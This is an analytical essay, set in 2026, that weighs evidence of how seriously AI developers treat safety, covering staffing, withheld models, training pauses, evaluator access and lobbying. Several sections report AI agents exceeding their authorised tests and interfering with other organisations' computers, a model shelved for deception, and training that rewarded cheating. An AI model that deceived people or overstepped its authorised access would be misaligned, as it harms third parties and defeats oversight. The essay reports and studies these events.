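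A few figures have come out piecemeal. In August OpenAI said that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it uses (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Monitoring therefore takes about 17% of the total (20 ÷ 120), which is a large recurring expense. It is quite different from what OpenAI pledged in 2023, however. OpenAI introduced the monitoring after its agents had attacked another company, and almost any firm would add safeguards after an incident like that. Superalignment was supposed to deal with a danger that had not arrived yet, so funding it would have been better evidence of foresight.

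Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI was also shifting resources towards safety that month. Altman has since said that this will have a cost but is worth it to maintain confidence that American companies are developing AI responsibly (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) that about 150 product engineers at Anthropic moved to security work from April.

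The biggest sum comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit connected to the company, which has initially committed $25 billion. OpenAI cited this commitment when the institute asked how it would keep AGI under control. However, the money is for curing disease as well as for "AI resilience", and the foundation hasn't said publicly how it will divide the money between them. It has promised to invest only the first $1 billion within a year. Most of the $25 billion could go to medical research, which would be worthwhile but wouldn't make AI models easier to control.

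### One ratio and its denominators

The best-known estimate of safety staffing comes from a March 2026 column by Bloomberg's Parmy Olson, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Olson (2026) wrote that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, and that investment in such jobs looked like "a rounding error" compared with spending on making models more powerful. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, which together employed more than 11,000. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves roughly 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic together.

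The share is 3.4% (373 ÷ 11,000). This is a journalist's estimate, and it isn't clear which jobs she counted. Even if the numbers are right, the share depends heavily on what is included in the numerator and denominator.

| What is being compared | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff and all staff, four companies | 373 ÷ 11,000 | 3.4% |
| The same, adding Anthropic's 150 engineers | 523 ÷ 11,000 | 4.8% |
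| OpenAI alone, with about 4,500 staff | 200 ÷ 4,500 | 4.4% |
| OpenAI with 8,000 staff and no more safety staff | 200 ÷ 8,000 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, counting only 1,500 researchers (an assumed figure) | 200 ÷ 1,500 | 13% |
| OpenAI, counting work done by AI agents | 200 ÷ 18,450 | 1.1% |

The totals for OpenAI come from Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), which reports that the company planned to employ 8,000 people by the end of the year. To keep safety staff at 4.4% of its workforce, OpenAI would have had to hire about 155 more of them in nine months.

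Dividing by all staff is unfair to a company with a large sales force, because hiring salespeople doesn't make a model more dangerous. Dividing by researchers is fairer and gives a much higher safety share. The last row gives a lower share by counting AI agents as workers. According to Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, OpenAI reported in September that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a human. If that held throughout the company, its 4,500 people would have the equivalent of another 13,950 workers. The safety share would be 1.1% if none of those worked on safety, but still 4.4% if the agents were divided in the same proportions as the people. Staff counts are becoming a poor guide to effort, and outsiders also can't see what the agents are working on.

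The numerator is just as hard to define. Counting Anthropic's 150 engineers would raise the four-company total by 40% and nearly double the number left for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of their work presumably stops agents from escaping, which is safety work by any definition. Some of it may protect valuable software from theft, which every technology company does. Training models on human feedback is even harder to classify, because safety researchers developed much of the technique and it later made chatbots pleasant enough to sell.

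Counting publications avoids these problems but has others. Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 from Anthropic and 233 Google DeepMind papers. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI and perhaps slightly at Google DeepMind, but clearly falling at Anthropic, the reverse of what their reputations would suggest. Readers pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate site that Finke hadn't searched, and that Google DeepMind publishes a great deal of ordinary science. The most serious objection was that companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, so a company that published one safety paper a year and kept all its other work, on capabilities, secret would score 100%. Finke largely anticipated this, and said the study accurately measured something only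 dubiously connected to what he wanted to know.

### Whether a third would be enough

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in Science in 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Stuart Russell and David Krueger, who now help to grade the companies, co-wrote the paper.

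A third is about ten times Olson's 3.4%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because research budgets include chips and exclude the sales force. If half of the 11,000 employees do research, a third of those would be about 1,830 people, still five times as many as Olson found. No plausible choice of denominator would explain a gap that large. Only a much broader definition of safety would, and the proposal's definition is already fairly broad, since it covers work on making models reliable and on preparing society for them.

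The authors chose the figure of a third because they wanted spending on safety to be comparable with spending on capabilities, not because they had calculated it. That is a sensible rule of thumb if one doesn't know how hard the problem is, but as with any spending target, a company can meet it by relabelling other work. Spending also isn't the same as progress. One of Finke's readers argued that none of the companies was doing anything that could prevent extinction, and that the world would be slightly safer without their safety teams, because governments would then find it easier to shut the companies down. Hardly anyone who works on safety would agree, but no staffing ratio can measure whether a safety team makes the world safer.

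Even so, 3.4%, or even 13%, is hard to reconcile with believing that one's own product has a 10–25% chance of causing a catastrophe. The best defence is that good safety researchers are scarce, so a company can't simply hire ten times as many. That defence doesn't apply to chips, which OpenAI's safety researchers were asking for in 2023.

### Studying what AI does to society

To understand most of the effects that worry the public, such as lost jobs and loneliness, someone has to study what happens to the people who use a model. These effects are not faults that an engineer could find in the model before release.

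Anthropic has had a societal impacts team for years. In December 2025 The Verge reported that the team had nine members, less than 0.5% of a company of more than 2,000 people. In March 2026 Anthropic combined it with its economists and the group that tests models for dangerous abilities to form the Anthropic Institute. In June the institute's leader, Marina Favaro, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's own work. Quartz reports that Claude was contributing more than 80% of the company's code, and that the median respondent in a survey of 130 employees thought they produced about four times as much with AI as without it.

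Anthropic presented these figures as a warning that AI might soon build its own successors. The figures could also help sell Claude, and they appeared in the same week as the draft prospectus. Findings that could hurt a company's sales are better evidence that its research on society is independent.

Anthropic has published some research on how AI affects the people who use it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Programmers are Anthropic's most important customers, yet the company published evidence to their employers that products like its own might stop junior staff from learning. Another study that winter found that users tended to give higher ratings to conversations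 in which Claude risked distorting their judgement.

OpenAI's record is partly similar. In 2023 its researchers helped to estimate that AI could affect at least 10% of the tasks of about 80% of American workers. In 2025 it worked with the MIT Media Lab on a four-week trial with nearly a thousand people. Those who used ChatGPT most each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The trial doesn't show that heavy use made them lonely, but OpenAI would not have published this result if it had been intent on hiding bad news.

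Wired reported in December 2025, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy. At least two members of its economic research team had left in the preceding months. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message to colleagues that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as OpenAI's advocate. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied in a memo that OpenAI should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it was releasing AI and people expected it to take responsibility for the results. OpenAI said it had widened the scope of the team's work.

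Kwon's position is a poor reason to withhold a finding about unemployment, because people need to know about a problem before they can solve it. It would be reasonable for a team that designs retraining schemes. The dispute also bears on Altman's later remark that nobody knows what to do about AI's effect on labour and capital, since letting the company's economists publish what they know would be one way to find out.

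Google DeepMind has produced long studies of this kind, including a 2024 report on the ethics of AI assistants and an analysis of some 200 reported cases of people misusing AI, most of which had required little technical skill. No public figure exists for how many people do this work. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules, and that researchers found it harder to release papers that might help competitors or show its Gemini models in a bad light. Restricting papers that might help competitors is ordinary commercial secrecy, and some people who worry about AI would welcome it. Restricting unflattering papers matters more here, because if few problems with Gemini are published, readers can't tell whether the company found few or withheld some.

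The same doubt applies to Anthropic, despite its better record, because it also chooses which of its studies to publish. Medical journals dealt with a similar problem by refusing to publish drug trials that companies had not registered in advance. AI companies could register their studies of society in the same way, at almost no cost. Releasing data also helps. Anthropic publishes some of the figures behind its regular reports on how people use Claude at work, so outside economists can look for unfavourable results themselves.

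## Whether they hold back when it costs them

Anthropic and OpenAI can fund safety research from their models' revenue. Withholding a model reduces that revenue, so it is a harder test of how seriously they take their systems' societal significance. In 2026 both companies withheld models and stopped some training, and Anthropic also turned down a powerful customer. Several of these decisions came after both companies' AI agents had gone beyond their authorised tests and interfered with other organisations' computers.

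### Models they kept from customers

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave Mythos only to selected organisations, which could use it to repair their own systems. By June Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5 to the public, so it gave up less than three months of public sales. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. In November organisations still had to apply for Mythos.

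Outsiders could easily check that Mythos wasn't on sale, but they couldn't easily check why. If criminals had used it to rob a bank, the bank might have sued Anthropic. A large model is also expensive to run, so a company short of chips loses less by rationing it. Even a company with no interest in safety would have had both of these reasons to restrict the model, so the restriction is only moderate evidence that Anthropic was worried.

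Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June because the government forced it to. Customers lost the model just as they would have if Anthropic had withdrawn it voluntarily, but a careless company would have been about as likely to comply as a serious one. The suspension therefore shouldn't count for or against Anthropic.

OpenAI voluntarily cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Reuters reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but found that it fell short in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had already reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra was out by 17 November, so customers waited at most about seven weeks longer than planned for a new flagship. The public could see that GPT-6.1 wasn't released, but OpenAI's embedded evaluators started work only in November, too late to observe the decision.

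Suppose an observer is 50% confident that OpenAI takes the danger seriously. The observer guesses that a serious company would shelve a model with such test results 60% of the time, and any other company 20%. (These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented.) The ratio is 3, so seeing the model shelved raises the observer's confidence to 75%.

The 20% may well be too low. A model that deceives people and strays from its task is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares after an embarrassing summer. If GPT-6.2 was already well advanced, OpenAI also gave up less by cancelling its predecessor than it seemed to. If these considerations raise the two figures to 70% and 40%, the ratio falls to 1.75 and the observer ends up 64% confident. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the test results and the date it began training GPT-6.2.

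### The Pentagon's terms

In February Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The contract it stood to lose was small compared with its other business, but the Pentagon also threatened to blacklist it, which could have driven away companies that also work for the Pentagon. The Pentagon carried out its threat by declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

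This refusal is unusually easy to verify. Outsiders mostly learn about a company's restraint from the company itself, which benefits from appearing restrained. Here, an angry customer had every reason to expose a refusal that wasn't real. The company may also have lost that customer for good, whereas a delayed model eventually goes on sale.

Commercial explanations are weaker here than for the withheld models. Defying the Pentagon may have pleased Anthropic's staff and some of the public, but an executive who cared only about money could have found a cheaper way to please them. The refusal is therefore strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe these two uses of AI are wrong or dangerous. It is much weaker evidence that they take the risk of losing control of AI seriously, because someone could hold firm views on surveillance and still rush to build superintelligence.

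### Pauses after something went wrong

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. At the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Mills and Sabin (2026) noted in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its own guardrails.

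Outsiders had no way to see how much training had stopped. Both companies asked METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, to review the incidents behind the pauses. But a review of the incidents can't show how many chips stood idle, or whether the companies used the chips for something else.

A company with no fear of catastrophe would also have had good reasons to pause. Its lawyers would have worried about how a court would view a company that continued the same training after its agents had interfered with other people's computers. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, and a second incident could have hurt the sales. Engineers would also have wanted to stop and fix the training. Nolan reports that both companies traced the behaviour partly to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. If the training rewards cheating, continuing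 it produces a model that cheats customers as well.

Suppose a serious company would pause after such an incident 95% of the time, and any other company 70% of the time. A pause is then about 1.4 times as likely from a serious company, so an observer who was 50% sure that the company was serious should now be 58% sure. Had the company carried on, the observer's confidence should have fallen to 14%, because a serious company is only one-sixth as likely to do that (5% against 30%). The pauses were close to the least that a serious company could do, so they are weak evidence of seriousness, although skipping them would have been strong evidence against it.

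Some people close to the industry felt much the same. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely thought to work at OpenAI, welcomed the pauses but wanted the next one to come "before there's any absurd loss of control events". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. He said the companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls.

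### A delay with no incident behind it

Anthropic's next delay came closer to what Roon had asked for. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He wrote that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. The most obvious explanations for the August pauses therefore don't apply here, so if the delay was real, it is better evidence of seriousness than the pauses were.

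It is harder to establish whether the pause was real. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter asked whether this was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned all along to spend the next six weeks on the later stages of their training. Another commenter replied that somebody would blow the whistle if Anthropic were using such a public announcement as cover for racing ahead. That is reassuring only if enough staff know what the original schedule was.

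The other measures in the announcement may have been a bigger sacrifice. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of people from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. Anthropic can still train a model in January on chips that stand idle in December, but it can't recover the capabilities work a senior researcher would have done during a year spent on security. Former colleagues of the people moved would also notice if the transfers were fake.

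Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Constantin adds that the pause will last until the company's misuse classifiers improve, and that some launches have already been delayed. A release pause costs revenue but does little to slow research, because Anthropic can keep using an unreleased model internally. The 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones is shorter but aimed at the research itself.

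Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it, closing at $106.45. The company had raised $81 billion in its stock-market debut on 19 November, the largest on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), but the shares had dipped below their $83 offer price the following week (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

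Other news may have moved the shares, and a one-day rise doesn't show that the delay cost the company nothing. But AI stocks had fallen in September, when Amodei and Altman first called for a slowdown, so investors may be getting used to the idea. If investors come to reward delays, companies that care nothing for safety will announce them too. The timing also fits the theory that companies become more cautious once they have investors' money, although Anthropic had presumably made some of these decisions before the sale.

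### Letting evaluators in

Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators permanent access. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, they would have the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without its editorial control. Anthropic was giving up some power over what the public learns about it. Unusually, the evaluators themselves are best placed to check whether it keeps this promise, since they can say so if they are locked out.

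METR had already started a long visit of this kind. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks between August and October examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The team saw internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, but didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

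The public received most of METR's conclusions but little of the evidence for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason, and people who want AI to slow down should have some sympathy with it. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions. But if a company can redact evaluators' evidence, readers have to take a good deal on trust, even when the company has no editorial control over what the evaluators publish.

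The visit produced one public disagreement. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version of the same report, in which the company thought it "plausible" that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

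Anthropic's safety policy attaches extra duties to models that could double the pace of progress, so the small difference between a 1.97-fold and a twofold speedup matters. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already. Constantin writes that by the end of November, Anthropic had said it met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

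This is the best evidence so far that evaluators can do more than improve a company's image. In the same month as Anthropic's share sale, METR contradicted the company about a number that had consequences for it, using data Anthropic had provided. Anthropic may also have hoped that giving evaluators access would reassure investors and persuade legislators to treat it leniently, but a company with only those motives would have preferred an evaluator with less access.

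### What followed the calls to slow down

Amodei wrote on 12 September that "we must slow the pace at which we improve" AI models, and Altman and Musk supported him. Eight weeks later, on 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research group Epoch AI's combined measure of many benchmarks. That was a record, according to Epoch's newsletter of 11 November, up from the 169 scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gain equalled a little over four months of progress at the usual rate. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2 within days.

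METR's figures show the same acceleration. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates "time horizons" for public models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. It has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

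Benchmarks can overstate a model's ability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave both models real tasks from Epoch's work, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled is also uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the internal models show that progress has sped up, though he notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that it hadn't, apart from one jump with Mythos. None of these figures is evidence that anybody slowed down.

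AP (2026) reported METR's finding about Anthropic under a headline that contrasted the acceleration with the calls for a slowdown. The dates make this contrast less damning than it sounds. METR, whose visit ended in October, compared the past year with the period before it, so most of what it measured happened before Amodei's essay. Anthropic had presumably also done much of the work on Fable 5.2 by then, but in the autumn it could still decide whether and when to release the model.

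The release doesn't contradict Amodei's call for pacing, because he was asking companies to slow down together and no law or public agreement yet required them to. But his essay also defined pacing as taking adequate time to align and safeguard models and letting outside evaluators confirm this, which a company could do alone. Three weeks after Fable 5.2 went on sale, Anthropic announced that it would hold back new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. This gives an evaluator an obvious reason to check whether Fable 5.2's safeguards were adequate, though it doesn't prove they weren't, since a stronger model needs stronger safeguards.

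Anthropic was also competing hard. It sold Fable 5.2 for less than the previous version, advertised output up to 30% faster, and offered an even faster mode for twice the price. A lower price doesn't make a model more dangerous, and it may bring in revenue that pays for safety work. But it puts pressure on competitors, and Anthropic says they are the reason it can't slow down much alone.

### How slow would have been slow enough

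Amodei's own estimates imply how much developers would need to slow down. He hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities, and feared that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months. To gain one year, developers would have to go at half their current speed if that danger is 12 months away at the current pace, or a third if it is six months away.

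Progress at half speed would still be fast, with time horizons on METR's measure doubling every 7.2 months and more than tripling in a year. That is close to the seven-month doubling time METR estimated in early 2025, before the recent acceleration. If METR is right that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, half speed would roughly return the company to its old pace. A company that wanted to show restraint could aim for this and let its evaluators report whether it had succeeded.

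Anthropic's measures so far would achieve much less. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, tried to model their effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). He estimated that delaying pretraining by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks the model slightly understates the effect.

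Lifland found the 14-day wait more useful. If it applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to impose would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians from very uncertain distributions, but even the longest delay is less than half of the year that Amodei hopes to gain.

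Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, since Amodei was measuring how much of its lead Anthropic gives up and Lifland how much time the world gains. The delay may therefore be good evidence that Anthropic is serious while being a poor precaution, which would help Anthropic on the test of consistency but not adequacy.

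Anthropic replies that it can't do much more alone. In June, according to Quartz, it argued that a single developer stopping would change who was in the lead without starting the wider deliberation the world needs. It said a credible slowdown would require several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic admitted that verification would be difficult, since "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos".

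Roger Dearnaley, one of the LessWrong commenters, defended this position by supposing that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops advanced AI first and a 60% chance if anyone else does. On those figures, Anthropic would reduce the chance of a good outcome by stopping alone. But the size of the reduction depends on how likely Anthropic is to be first. If that likelihood is 30%, taking part raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to 66%. If Anthropic's presence also makes everyone else hurry, and this lowers the chance by more than six percentage points, the world would be better off without it. Dearnaley's figures also assume that Anthropic is much safer than its competitors, and an outsider would most like to know whether that is true.

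Lifland would go much further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious. He would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume the work only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and even then as slowly as he could without losing. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time safety requires. Amodei hopes for a year or two, but Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so careful pacing within the United States would not be enough.

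Neither of them can point to much restraint elsewhere in the industry. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei asked Congress for a speed limit on AI that improves AI, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the leap in its latest Gemini model.

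## Whether they seek rules that would bind them

Amodei risks little by asking Congress for a speed limit unless Congress grants it. President Trump has dismissed talk of AI endangering humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). For most of 2026, an executive could therefore demand strict federal rules with little chance of getting them. A company's conduct towards bills that might pass is better evidence of whether it wants rules. So are its leaders' political donations, because donors have to choose which side to support.

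### Anthropic and the state laws

In 2025 Congress considered barring states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei opposed the idea in a newspaper article, calling it "far too blunt an instrument" (quoted in *In 10 years, all bets are off*). He proposed a federal transparency standard instead. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that Anthropic also helped pass laws in California, New York and Illinois. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster describe what those laws require.

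| Measure | What it does | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year federal freeze (2025) | Would have stopped states from regulating AI | Opposed |
| California's SB 53 | Requires safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports within 15 days | Supported |
| New York's RAISE Act | Requires safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours | Supported |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Requires annual independent audits from 2028 | Supported |

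Much of this was easy for Anthropic to support. Its safety framework had been public since 2023, and a first violation of New York's law will cost at most $1 million. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year brings in that much in about ten minutes. Amodei concedes that transparency laws are not enough, but says they felt like all that was possible while most policymakers still saw AI as an ordinary technology. The Illinois audits are more demanding, because an auditor may find something the company would rather not publish.

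Anthropic's support for these laws therefore shows mainly that it was willing to have its existing practices made compulsory. Its opposition to the freeze is better evidence, since the freeze would have spared it all three laws and it could have kept quiet.

Anthropic's view of pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, has shifted. In June its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its proposed framework, called for "surgical" pre-emption, with federal law overriding state laws on the safety functions it covered but leaving matters such as child safety to the states. By the end of November, according to Parekh, Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly a floor, which states could exceed in most areas. That would expose Anthropic to more regulation, so the company's commercial interests do not easily explain the shift. However, Democrats had just won both houses of Congress,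 and he may have been adjusting his position to suit them.

### The money on each side

All the large developers lobby the federal government. *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* (digi.no) reports Financial Times figures for the first half of 2026. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) and POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* cover the third quarter.

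| Company | Period in 2026 | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January–June | $2.22 million, almost double the year before |
| Anthropic | January–June | $3.53 million, almost triple the year before |
| Google | January–June | About $6.5 million, much as in earlier years |
| Meta | July–September | $5.9 million |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | July–September | About $7.5 million, up 61% in a year |

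These totals don't show what the lobbyists asked for, because they would count spending in support of a stricter law the same way as spending against it.

Election spending is more informative. The two main networks are super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of the candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors in the company funded Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), it aimed to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who pushed them. A rival network, Public First, which favours tighter regulation, started some months later to counter it. Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that none of it was spent on elections,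 although such a gift can free the recipient's other money for campaigning.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose one candidate, Alex Bores. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) describes him as a New York legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. He lost in June, but said the spending had helped to "elevate the issue of AI". It may also have discouraged other legislators from writing AI bills.

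The networks then became much less active. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election, and campaign-finance experts told Sledge that the industry had noticed how unpopular it was. By late October Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and reported having $34 million left, which it could use against other legislators who write AI bills.

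Campaign Legal Center, a group that wants limits on political money, counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors before the midterms in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). That sum is a fair measure of the industry's power, but it combines donors who were working against each other. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, made a similar mistake when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

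Brockman may sincerely prefer one national rule to fifty state ones, as many businesses do, but Congress hadn't passed one, so defeating the state laws would have left OpenAI with hardly any rules. His donations are better evidence of which laws he wants than the essay he wrote with Altman in November, because the donations cost a lot of money. They are weaker evidence of what the rest of OpenAI wants, since many of its researchers have publicly asked for the government's help.

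### What the companies called for in 2026

On 4 June the Anthropic Institute published the essay that called a lone pause futile. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes its statement that Anthropic expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The essay added that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Anthropic promised to spend the following months discussing how companies might coordinate.

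Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* followed within a week. He wanted governments to treat powerful models somewhat like aircraft. Outside testers would check every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a release only if the model failed, and the law would include protections against political favouritism. He added that AI might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and would then need stricter rules.

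By then OpenAI had its own framework, which called for evaluations of severe risks, transparency reports that readers could compare across companies, and a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal agency that tests models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined the framework that month and argued that it read like a list of obligations but was really a sequence "with unstated prerequisites". For example, companies can't publish comparable reports until somebody has settled what they should measure.

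On 28 July employees of several companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Their main request was for the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They didn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they didn't want a pause but did want the option of one.

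A copy of the public list saved that day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of all the signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. Jacob Coxon also signed, six weeks before he resigned. Altman, Hassabis and Zuckerberg were not among the prominent names at the top of the list.

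The petition is good evidence that worry about the pace of AI extends well beyond Anthropic. But signing it is little indication of what anyone would give up, because a signatory could support "tools" and later oppose every use of them.

Amodei's November essay went furthest. Parekh summarises its five principles for legislation:

- Developers would assess the risks of every frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
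- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models and could stop a training run as well as a release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company.
- Developers would wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).
- An agency would hold back models that reached certain capabilities without adequate safeguards. In September Amodei had also considered capping the computing power used for capabilities research, but he now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer.

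Parekh points out that the powers over training are close to a licence to train. In June, Amodei had proposed only a power over releases. He also wants companies that comply to remain liable for harm, which a company mainly seeking legal protection would be unlikely to request.

All of these calls leave a good deal open.

| Call | Condition attached | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Institute, June | Others at the frontier verifiably slow down too | What starts and ends a pause, and who decides |
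| Petition, July | None, since it asks only for tools | Who would use the tools, and when |
| Altman and Brockman, November | Companies share the limits and prove safeguards before raising them | Where the first limit lies and who enforces it |
| Amodei, November | A law covers every frontier developer | Which agency decides, and where states may not go further |

Anthropic's statements are also hard to reconcile. In June its institute wanted the world to have the option of a pause and expected Anthropic to join one. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He may have meant a general halt, while the institute had in mind a short, verified pause in an emergency. But a competitor deciding whether to trust Anthropic's offer would want to know whether Anthropic still intends to honour it.

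### Testing the charge of regulatory capture

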